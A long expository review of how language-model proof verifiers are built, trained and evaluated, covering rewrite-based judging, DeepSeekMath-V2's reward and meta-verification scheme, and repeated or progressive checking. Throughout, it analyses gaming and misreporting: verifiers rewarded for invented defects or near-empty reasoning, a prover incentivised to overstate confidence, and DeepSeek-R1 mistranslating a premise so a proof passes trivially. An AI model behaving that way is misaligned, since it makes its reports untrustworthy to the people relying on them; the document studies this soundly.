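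The result for hidden premises is the strongest evidence so far that rewriting a proof helps with the problem this kind of verifier is meant to solve. The prediction that rewriting doesn't help with other kinds of error is less well tested. The holistic judge missed only two of the 43 arithmetic errors, circular arguments and misapplied theorems, which left almost no room for improvement. The equal scores on these errors are therefore consistent with the prediction, but also with the theory that step-by-step judging helps with every kind of error.

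Both conditions used the same model, the same 95 arguments and web search, so Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the gap to the rewrite format. But by their own description, the holistic condition lacked the before-and-after view, the specialised judges and the division into steps. It also used one call per argument, while the structured condition used many. The experiment supports the whole package but doesn't show how much the completeness rule contributes. Switching off only that rule would test this. Gupta and colleagues list a run labelled "minus-completeness", but they don't say what they removed or which run to compare it with.

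In the small test, neither system ended up rejecting any of the six clean proofs, but with so few proofs, a true false-rejection rate of 39% would still produce this result one time in twenty. The results section gives no false-rejection count for the 15 clean arguments in the larger test, so readers can't calculate d′, and some of the improvement could come from a lower threshold for rejection. The improvement was concentrated in hidden premises, which counts slightly against this explanation. But a judge that had merely become more willing to reject might well find most of its extra objections there, because almost every argument leaves some premise unstated.

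### Does the rewriter record every change?

Completeness of change is a rule about the trace, so it can't guarantee that the trace matches the original solution. Even within the trace, no program computes the differences between states, so the judges have to find them by reading both states. Saldivar and Slivinski list an explicit comparison of states as a future improvement, and they warn that changes are harder to audit if the formalizer paraphrases a whole state when only one phrase needed to change.

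In the number theory example, the formalizer could accidentally hide the missing premise. Mathematicians so often write "let a be an integer not divisible by p" that a language model might add that condition to the initial state. The check on the initial state should catch this if the judge carefully compares that state with the problem.

Or suppose the problem does imply the premise, but the author never noticed that the proof needed it. The formalizer could add a correct transition that derives the premise, and every judge would be right to accept. Theoria would then have approved an argument the author didn't make. This hardly matters for Theoria's main purpose, deciding whether to trust an answer. But for someone grading the author's proof, it is a false acceptance, and the repair loop makes this more likely by letting the formalizer submit a corrected proof.

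The planted-error test provides little evidence about this danger, because none of the results measure how often a rewrite removes an error. The description of the larger test mentions the judges and the before-and-after format but not the formalizer. Theoria's five misses could all be exposure failures, which would call for a better formalizer, or all be judge failures, which would call for better judges.

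*LeanSide* (2026) has the most direct evidence that rewriting can remove mistakes. It describes a teaching tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, step by step, so that Lean can check them. Experts compared the translations with what 23 students had written. The tool had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). A verifier that reads only the translation would therefore miss errors much more often than the 3% rate across all steps suggests.

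In 12 cases the tool had silently corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but Lean wouldn't compile the statement until the model fixed the slip, and the model kept trying until it compiled. Theoria's formalizer doesn't have to produce code that compiles, so it may be less likely to correct such slips. But Theoria's judges send objections back, which could have a similar effect.

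A second study shows that one rewrite can expose a missing premise that another leaves hidden. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic puzzles into Lean and then, in a separate stage, prove the conclusions. One puzzle says that a competitor won at a certain place and that an event was held there, and the conclusion is about winning at the event. Proving it requires a rule connecting a win at the place to a win at the event, which the puzzle doesn't supply.

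In Saldivar and Slivinski's terms, only GPT-5 exposed the gap. It translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Anyone comparing the two stages can see the addition, and GPT-5 also reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about winning at the event, after noting in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Its proof succeeded, and a judge would find nothing in it to object to.

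Across all the two-stage runs, GPT-5 added axioms 107 times and DeepSeek-R1 only once, while DeepSeek-R1's errors were in the translation. How much a rewrite exposes therefore depends on the model that writes it as well as on the format.

### Comparing the rewrite with the original

The obvious safeguard is to check the rewrite against the original. Barkallah and colleagues' verifier rewrites a proof as modules with stated premises and conclusions, under instructions not to "silently fix" anything. A separate call then checks each module against the original proof for strengthened claims, omitted arguments and added repairs. If it finds any, the rewriter tries again, up to three attempts in all.

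Removing this comparison lowered performance on Hard2Verify only slightly and saved about a quarter of the cost. Silent repairs may be rare, or the last stage of the pipeline could be catching them, since it rereads the author's original steps with a warning not to excuse a gap because the rewrite tried to fill it. When Barkallah and colleagues kept the flags from the rewritten proof but removed this final regrading, the system did worse than an ordinary judge. The final stage also filters out trivial objections, so faithfulness doesn't account for all of that drop. Even so, the result is reason to be wary of any verifier that judges only the rewritten text.

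*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that relies less on the rewriter to notice what is missing. The method translates each step into a logical formula and tests whether the earlier statements entail it. If those statements neither entail nor contradict the step, a language model proposes premises that would make it follow, and the method discards any that conflict with what the argument has already established. In the number theory example, the test would fail and the model would probably propose "p does not divide a".

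A faithful rewrite exposes an unstated premise even if the rewriter never noticed it. But a premise that is consistent with everything in the problem can still be unjustified. For example, "p does not divide a" contradicts nothing in the problem, but it is false when p = 7 and a = 14.

### Planted errors and natural ones

People who plant errors tend to choose ones that suit their purpose. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of 77 proofs, most with an inserted error, in which logical gaps are the largest group. The stated reason is that such gaps are easier to control and to spot right away. A planted gap has a known location and the rest of the argument is normally sound, whereas an author who makes a natural error usually believes the step, builds on it, and words the surrounding text to match. In Theoria's test, the same team also devised the format, the error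 categories and the predictions.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example of a naturally occurring gap that rewriting exposed in a model's solution to an olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The set {1, −2}, for example, satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewrite put the early result next to the proof that relied on it, and the verifier caught the difference.

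A single run of the verifier found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified in the 16 research proofs from First Proof's second batch, while an ordinary judge found 54%. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come merely from a lower threshold for reporting errors. However, the difference is about three errors, and the verifier's modules don't follow Theoria's completeness rule.

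The evidence on how Theoria itself handles natural errors comes from Gupta and colleagues, who ran the system with small open models on science and mathematics questions. The judges rejected steps 1,878 times and gave 4,547 reasons. Hidden premises made up 44.4% of these reasons, followed by misapplied theorems at 24.6%. The judges therefore often raise the objection the format was designed to produce. However, nobody checked whether the objections were right, and no judge read the ordinary prose for comparison.

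Gupta and colleagues also had an outside model audit 105 solutions to science questions that Theoria had accepted. The auditor found an unsupported step in 20 of them and an incorrect step in another 14. If the auditor was right, Theoria was still accepting unjustified steps even though it was supposed to account for every change. But the auditor received only the final entry of each state, so it may have marked a premise as missing when the full list contained it. Theoria's judges in these runs were copies of Qwen3-14B, a far weaker model than GPT-5.5, and Gupta and colleagues didn't repeat the audit with stronger judges.

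## How are models trained to justify their verdicts on proofs?

Sun's agent and Theoria's judges are general-purpose models that follow long instructions. A developer can also train a model specifically to check proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether the model learns to give good reasons for its verdicts therefore depends largely on whether the score rewards them.

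### A correct score for an invented reason

The DeepSeek verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis, and gives the proof a score. A complete proof with every step clearly demonstrated gets 1. A generally correct proof with omitted details or minor errors gets 0.5. A proof gets 0 if it has fatal errors or severe omissions, or if it doesn't address the problem. A justification gap can therefore lower the score to 0.5 or 0, depending on its size. A proof that relies on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result, whereas Sun's agent would accept a precise source.

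Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems for training from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of mistakes, so the team had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs using the rubric.

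If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the response contains two set phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the analysis is true. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because it leaves out a case. A verifier that also gives it 0.5, but for a supposed error in a correct line of algebra, earns the full reward.

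Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check of whether the problems a verifier reports exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are mistaken and 0.5 if only some are. Otherwise it gets 1, or 0.5 if it expresses something inaccurately or its score doesn't match the defects it found. The verifier's reward then became

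R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Here is what the two formulas pay for the proof with the omitted case, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly:

| Verifier's response | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the omitted case, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the omitted case, adds an invented defect, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented defect, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
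| Finds nothing wrong, scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Meta-verification removes the reward for inventing defects, but it has a side effect that Shao and colleagues don't discuss. A verifier that detects a possible gap but can't identify it now gets more reward for giving the proof full marks than for guessing at a defect. This applies only to proofs that deserve 0.5, which are the ones with omitted details, because giving full marks to a proof that deserves 0 gets no reward.

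On held-out proofs, the verifier's objections became more trustworthy, with the average quality of its analyses rising from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its proof scores didn't change. The improvement in quality is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier measured it, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly.

### Reasons for rejecting and reasons for accepting

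The verifier's prompt requires something like expansion. The analysis must present the key steps of the proof, or the steps the verifier doubted, and discuss whether each is accurate. For correct steps, it must explain why the verifier doubted them and "why they are indeed correct". For example, if the verifier doubted that a is even whenever a² is even, it might expand the step slightly by writing that every odd number has an odd square.

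This is only partial expansion, though. The verifier chooses which steps to discuss, so it leaves out any gap it doesn't notice. Its explanation of a step can be a full derivation or just a sentence saying the step is fine. The prompt also has no rule like Sun's that a step stays open until the verifier has derived it, so the verifier can fail to explain a step and still give the proof a score of 1.

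The reward does little to make up for this. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier does not assess any positive remarks about a proof, whether or not they are reasonable. If an analysis reports no errors, the meta-verifier must treat that as reasonable even when the proof is obviously wrong. This division of labour makes sense because the score reward already penalises missed errors. But a verifier that accepts a sound proof for a bad reason, or for hardly any reason, normally still earns full marks. Any pressure to justify acceptance well is indirect, in that working through a step may help the verifier reach the right score.

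*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which adapts meta-verification to checking images, also requires its verifier to give a rationale only when the verdict is negative. In AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues used a model to compare each verifier's reasoning with experts' notes on the same proof. When a verdict needed good reasons to count as correct, the share of flawed proofs correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points, while the share of sound proofs correctly accepted barely changed. Models may almost always accept sound proofs for good reasons, but it seems at least as likely that the grader had little to compare those reasons with, since the experts' notes on a flawed proof identify the fatal step and a sound proof doesn't have one.

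Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, show that rewarding only the verdict can degrade a verifier's reasoning. Early in training, their verifiers tended to accept proofs, and these responses were short because only a rejection has to locate a flaw. One standard training method gives every response the same total weight regardless of length, so each word of a short response counts for more. Under that method, the verifier drifted towards almost empty reasoning while its reward still looked good. A second standard method, which gives longer responses more total weight, produced long, repetitive ones. Yang and colleagues blended the two methods and used another model to withhold the reward from responses with loops, repeated phrases or abrupt conclusions. That model checks only whether the reasoning reads normally and doesn't assess the mathematics.

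### Training the prover to admit its errors

DeepSeekMath-V2 also writes proofs, and the verifier's score serves as the reward for that. But when Shao and colleagues asked the prover to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to write a proof Y followed by a self-analysis Z, using the verifier's rubric, and rewarded both:

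R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the prover's own score, 1 − |s′ − s|, multiplied by the meta-verification grade for the self-analysis. If the format is right and the self-analysis gets a grade of 1, the rewards are as follows:

- A wrong proof that the prover honestly scores 0 earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.24.
- A wrong proof that the prover calls correct earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.
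- A correct proof that the prover scores 1 earns 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 = 1.

A proof with a minor gap earns 0.62 if the prover scores it 0.5 and 0.50 if the prover calls it complete. The prover always earns more by scoring a given proof honestly, but it gains the most by writing a better proof. To earn the 0.24 for a wrong proof, the prover must admit that the proof is wrong and identify real defects, because a self-evaluation that lists invented defects gets a meta-verification grade of 0.

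However, the formula doesn't require the prover to be sure of its proof. Suppose a proof is either perfect, with probability p, or worthless. Calling it perfect adds an average of 0.24p through the second term, while admitting failure adds at most 0.24(1 − p). Calling it perfect scores higher whenever p is above one half, so a prover that is 60% confident should give itself full marks. Sun's rule would leave a step open at that level of confidence.

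It isn't clear how much the self-analysis term contributes. A team at Nvidia largely copied DeepSeek's reward design in 2026 but set the weights to 1 and 0, which removed the term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that a system partly trained this way still won a gold medal, but they don't compare it with one trained with the term.

### Labels without experts

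As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof. When an analysis reports a defect, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most assessments agree with it. The proof is labelled with the lowest score that any analysis gave, provided that enough valid analyses gave that score. If no analysis reported a genuine defect, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to experts.

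This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figures. The procedure treats a proof as sound when no analysis finds a flaw in it. If every analysis misses a gap, the proof enters the training data as complete, and the next verifier learns to accept the gap.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, describe DeepSeek's pipeline as costly, hard to reproduce and dependent on human judgments at several stages. They trained a much smaller prover on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then improved it with an off-the-shelf grader and a separate marking scheme for each problem. One example scheme gives a point to solutions that "state or prove" a certain inequality. Olympiads normally give partial credit this way, but it means the prover can earn reward for an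 unproved assertion.

### The contest results

DeepSeekMath-V2's results made the method famous, though other systems have done better in the year since. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four problems plus part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's own experts also graded it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half.

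Other figures come from the system's own verifier. These include the comparison on 91 in-house problems, where DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, and the improvement from repeated revision on problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. DeepSeekMath-V2, unlike its competitors, had been trained to write proofs that this verifier scores highly, so the comparison with them is not very informative.

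The contest results show that the verifier is useful for choosing proofs. Every problem the experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of the system's checks. For the other problems, the system usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts. But the results cover a few dozen final proofs, and Shao and colleagues don't report how often their verifier accepts flawed proofs or rejects sound ones.

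### Sharper judgment or a different threshold

Mahdavi and colleagues tested what a verifier learns when the reward depends only on its verdict. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,000 competition proofs with human labels. Training largely removed the differences in how strictly the model judged proofs under different prompts.

When the model started with a fairly lenient prompt, training cut false acceptances on the 204 competition proofs by about three quarters, judging by the published precision figures. The share of sound proofs it accepted fell only from almost 100% to 95%. When it started with Huang and Yang's strict prompt, training raised the share of sound proofs it accepted from 87% to 96%, but also increased false acceptances by about half. Training therefore seems to have moved both versions towards a similar threshold for accepting proofs.

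On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, training with the lenient prompt reduced acceptance of wrong answers from about 44% to 10%, but also reduced acceptance of right answers from 67% to 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model became better calibrated and better at noticing bad style, such as missing justifications, without understanding the mathematics any better. Noticing missing justifications is useful in a verifier meant to catch hand-waving, but a model that recognises unjustified proofs by their style could probably be fooled by one written in a confident style.

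Rewarding only the verdict can also teach a verifier to rely on irrelevant features. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a simple rule on the data set that supplied the training proofs. The rule accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three dashes and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It classified 65% of the test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the sound proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

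Kong and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether it helps to reward the analysis too. Their reward depends on how well a verifier's analysis matches the experts' notes, including where the experts found the errors. They added components to the training one at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs. I've omitted only the last stage, which changes how many times the verifier reads a proof.

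| Training | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.7 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and the analysis | 66.1% | 72.1% | 1.0 |
| The same, with more difficult proofs added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| The same, with repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 1.6 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. Rewarding only the verdict mostly made the verifier stricter. Rewarding the analysis as well helped it reject more flawed proofs without rejecting more sound ones, but the difference is four or five proofs at most. DeepSeek's verifier didn't become more accurate when its analyses were graded, possibly because its meta-verifier had no expert notes and couldn't penalise an analysis for overlooking the real flaw.

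The largest improvement came from adding about 1,200 sound proofs to the training data. Kong and colleagues made these by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then keeping the repaired proofs that stronger models approved. Most of the earlier training proofs had been flawed, which had apparently biased the verifier toward judging proofs flawed.

### The gaps that trained verifiers still miss

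Few studies count missed gaps separately from other errors. For *ProofVerifier*, the researchers sorted the 97 flawed proofs in their test set by hand, and more than half had what they call an incomplete logic flow. The 8-billion-parameter verifier rejected 42.7% of these before training and 56.8% afterwards. For proofs that relied on unjustified assumptions, the rate rose from 53.3% to 61.7%. The larger versions were more accurate overall, but the breakdown by error type covers only the smallest one.

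Training on individual steps gives a verifier more direct feedback about gaps. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof both as a sentence and in Lean, without showing them whether Lean accepted it. The first step that Lean rejects and every step after it are labelled "incorrect". A second model filters out failures that come only from the Lean code. Of the 10,634 labelled proofs, 4,264 contain an error. The most common first error is an unjustified assumption, such as assuming in a proof about groups that conjugation by y leaves x unchanged.

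The verifier sees only the sentences. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it flags. Multiplying the shares usually keeps a verifier from scoring well by giving every step the same label. In the group theory proof, steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has an R_step of 1 × ½, so its total reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The verifier must write some reasoning before it labels the steps, but the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains.

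On Hard2Verify, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a balanced accuracy of 72.8% for whole solutions. The same model scored 63.1% when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it on an older collection of human labels for problems with short answers. Large commercial models did better without special training, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary judge, so some of the improvement may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

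The labels also contain many mistakes. Claude Opus 5 reread 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of them correct and properly justified. Most of these were probably sound steps whose Lean versions had failed for technical reasons. A verifier trained on such labels learns to catch real gaps, but also to flag sound steps as gaps.

Moshkov and colleagues give the most detailed figures for a strong system. They trained one version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on a large collection of worked examples, including 236,360 proof checks and 52,016 meta-verifications, and another with DeepSeek's reward for writing proofs. They then used both as verifiers, with the same 0, 0.5 and 1 rubric. In an audit of 300 difficult proofs, each version scored every proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight scores were 1. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro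 and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs were correct.

The original, general-purpose model accepted 31.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 22.8% of the sound ones. The version trained on worked checks accepted only 4.5% of the flawed proofs but rejected 69.1% of the sound ones. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so training seems to have made the model much stricter without making it better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. The comparison is slightly unfair because the team chose the 300 proofs partly according to the trained versions' scores. For the contest, the system required unanimous approval from both trained versions, which reduced false acceptances to 1.1%, or two proofs.

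That figure may be too low, because the jury can share the verifiers' mistakes. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its verifiers and the jury had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from the two problems on which the official graders gave it one point each. The verifiers had not fully accepted either proof, but they still rated both too highly.

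One of the two falsely accepted proofs in the audit had only a small quantifier error, and the jury gave it 6 points out of 7. The other, which got 0, relied on an invalid claim that the columns of an arrangement could be permuted without changing the problem, and a counterexample shows that its final answer is wrong. Each of the three versions of the model judged this proof eight times, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks. A verifier that had to derive the symmetry claim might have failed to do so, but a model that accepted the claim 24 times might also have written an invalid derivation of it.

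## Does the gain come from expansion, or from reading smaller pieces more often?

A verifier that expands every step also reads a small part of the proof at a time and calls the model many times, which gives it more chances to catch a flaw. Either could improve its verdicts even if the derivations were useless. The results so far leave this possibility open. Most of SelfCheck's improvement seems to have come from narrowing the context, and Sun's simpler separate-sentence pipeline tied with the full expansion procedure. It therefore helps to look at a method that reads small parts repeatedly but never asks for a derivation.

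### Repeating the check or dividing the proof

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, describe such a method. (They are a different team from Huang and Yang, who wrote the strict grading prompt.) Their verifier rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports a serious error. They tested three versions:

- Simple verification gives the whole proof to the model n times.
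- Vertical verification cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines and checks each chunk once.
- Progressive verification checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops as soon as a check finds an error, and it doesn't split chunks below a minimum size.

With n rounds, progressive verification makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks. The usual setting has three rounds and a minimum chunk of six lines, so a proof gets up to seven checks.

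All of these are rating verifiers. The prompt for a whole proof contains instructions to check the calculations, the conditions of any theorems, and whether the solution relies on extra assumptions, but to forgive minor errors that are easy to fix. To accept a proof, the model only has to return "true" and mention any minor issues. The prompt for a chunk is similar, and it includes the whole problem and the whole proof as context. The model therefore reads just as much text to check a chunk as to check a whole proof, but it is instructed to look for errors in only one part.

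Huang and colleagues used three sets of proofs. The first, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human graders scored them from 0 to 7, and only a 7 counts as correct here. Most of the experiments used a subset of 300. The second set was the 200 solutions from Hard2Verify. The third, QiuZhen-Bench, draws on 1,054 problems from a university mathematics contest and from doctoral qualifying exams at Tsinghua University. GPT-5 labelled these proofs, so results on this set measure how closely weaker models agree with GPT-5.

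On all three sets, strong and weak models accepted similar shares of the sound proofs but differed widely in how many flawed ones they caught. Progressive verification raised balanced F1 for almost every model. Weaker models improved the most, but they also had the largest drop in the number of sound proofs they accepted.

### Why majority voting fails

In Huang and colleagues' preliminary test, repeating the check more times barely changed the results when the verifier took a majority vote, but kept improving them when a single objection was enough to reject.

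Suppose a single check notices a certain flaw 30% of the time, and that five checks are independent. A majority of them will object only 16% of the time, but at least one will object 83% of the time. More generally, if each check is right with probability p, a majority of k checks (k odd) is right with probability

P_k = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summing over j from (k + 1)/2 to k.

This rises with k when p is above one half and falls when p is below it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes the effect in judgments of coding agents. On about a fifth of the items, the model gpt-oss-120b was wrong more often than right. A single vote was correct on 10.5% of these, and a majority of five on 4.4%. (A majority of nine was correct on none, but only because the researchers had used the same nine votes to pick out these items.)

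Mahdavi and colleagues ran into the same problem with proofs. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed solutions to two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and taking the majority of five judgments didn't fix this.

Majority voting and rejecting on any objection both set a threshold on the number of objections, though. If majority voting fails, the votes may still contain useful information, and the threshold may just be too high for a verifier that misses most flaws. A threshold between the two can work well. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of overly agreeable judges, describes a panel of 14 models on a task outside mathematics. Letting any four of them veto an output reduced the largest error to 2.8%, compared with 4.8% for a simple majority.

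### How much of the improvement is strictness?

For GPT-5-mini on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, progressive verification lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 0.917 to 0.850 and raised balanced F1 from 0.768 to 0.833. It rejected 0.816 of the flawed proofs. The share that a single check rejected follows from the formula for balanced F1. If a is the share of sound proofs accepted and F₁ is the balanced F1, the share of flawed proofs rejected is

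r = aF₁ / (2a − F₁) = (0.917 × 0.768) / (1.834 − 0.768) ≈ 0.661.

These rates give d′ and *c*, which measure discrimination and threshold. The rejection rate for a single check and the last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 91.7% | 66.1% | 76.8 | 1.80 | 0.49 |
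| Progressive, up to 7 checks | 85.0% | 81.6% | 83.3 | 1.94 | 0.07 |

The threshold moved a lot, but discrimination (d′) hardly changed. If GPT-5-mini had kept its original d′ of 1.80 and only become strict enough to reject 15% of the sound proofs, it would have rejected about 78% of the flawed ones. Greater strictness alone would therefore produce about 12 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra detection.

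The remaining gain of 0.14 in d′ may be due to chance. If 300 of the 1,000 proofs are sound, for example, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1. But the labels may also understate the improvement, since Huang and colleagues' manual review found that some of the disputed rejections were justified.

Repeating the whole-proof check seems to have improved discrimination more than progressive verification did. In a comparison of costs using GPT-5-mini, twelve checks reached a balanced F1 of 0.87, against 0.85 for progressive verification and 0.78 for one check. The last two scores match those for the 300-proof subset, where d′ was about 2.1 for progressive verification and 1.9 for one check. A balanced F1 of 0.87 implies a d′ of at least 2.2. With 300 proofs, each d′ could easily be off by 0.2, but the results suggest that a verifier can improve its judgment somewhat just by rereading the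 same text.

The gain could plausibly come from repeated reading, because a model may detect a flaw on one reading and miss it on another. If it sometimes flags flawed proofs but never flags most sound ones, repeated checks separate the two better than a single check.

Progressive verification, which divides the proof, used about a fifth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the twelve whole-proof checks. Huang and colleagues also used both methods to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO. Without verification, the model scored 13 points out of 42. It scored 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round and 22 with progressive verification, which used about 25% fewer tokens. However, this was a single run of each method, and one problem accounted for four points of the five-point difference.

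### Why seven checks act like two

Let a now be the chance that one check accepts a sound proof, and b the chance that it accepts a flawed one. If the verifier makes n independent checks and rejects on any objection, then

false rejection = 1 − aⁿ and false acceptance = bⁿ.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same expressions for unanimous acceptance, and notes that a blind spot shared by the checks can stop false acceptance from falling this fast. For GPT-5-mini on the full set, a is 0.917 and b is about 0.339:

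| | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 2 independent checks | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Predicted, 7 independent checks | 45.5% | 0.05% |
| Observed, progressive verification | 15.0% | 18.4% |

Seven checks therefore worked about as well as two independent ones, though they caught slightly fewer flaws. This comparison isn't entirely fair. Short proofs get fewer than seven checks, and a chunk check is probably less likely to object to a sound proof than a whole-proof check, since it covers less of the proof.

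The twelve whole-proof checks are a cleaner test because they all use the same prompt. A single check accepted 92.3% of the sound proofs in the subset. If the checks were independent, all twelve would accept only 0.923¹² ≈ 38% of them, and balanced F1 would drop to about 0.55. The actual score of 0.87 requires at least 76% of the sound proofs to have passed all twelve checks, so the verdicts must be strongly correlated.

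For instance, 76% of sound proofs might never draw an objection, while the other 24% each draw one in about a third of checks. A single check would wrongly reject about 8% of sound proofs, and twelve checks about 24%. More checks would hardly raise that rate, because the verifier would already have rejected nearly every sound proof it ever objects to.

When a verifier checks flawed proofs repeatedly, later checks catch a smaller share of those that remain, because the surviving flaws are mostly ones the verifier is bad at detecting. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each flawed answer its own chance α of passing a check. The average false-acceptance rate after n checks is then E[αⁿ], which is at least as high as (E[α])ⁿ, the rate for independent checks. If the verifier never detects some flaws (α = 1), repeating the check won't remove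 them.

In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct. Each check accepts all of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 0.2% if the verdicts were independent.

Extra checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. In another example, a check accepts correct answers 67% of the time on average, but few correct answers pass nearly every time. The share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks eliminate correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so this could happen with a real proof verifier, but we don't know how often it does.

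Using several different models is only a partial solution. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. By the usual formula, m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), those ten judges count as about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was 0.56 among the most accurate frontier judges, even though they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is worth only two or three independent ones. These results are not specific to proofs.

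### Asking different questions

Repeated checks may also fail together because they use the same prompt. In simulations for *VStress* (2026), a majority vote of five independent checks improved balanced accuracy by 11 percentage points over a single check. When the prompt gave the checks a shared source of error, the improvement was only 5 points, although each check was as accurate on its own as before.

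In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Claude Code produced twelve prompts, which together exposed the errors in all but a handful of the proofs. With the strictest prompt alone, gpt-oss-120b found 108 errors. But the prompts were too strict to use individually, and with one of them the model rejected 37% of sound proofs.

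A second search produced a more balanced verifier that makes twelve calls. Five use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts, for instance to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asks. The verifier accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

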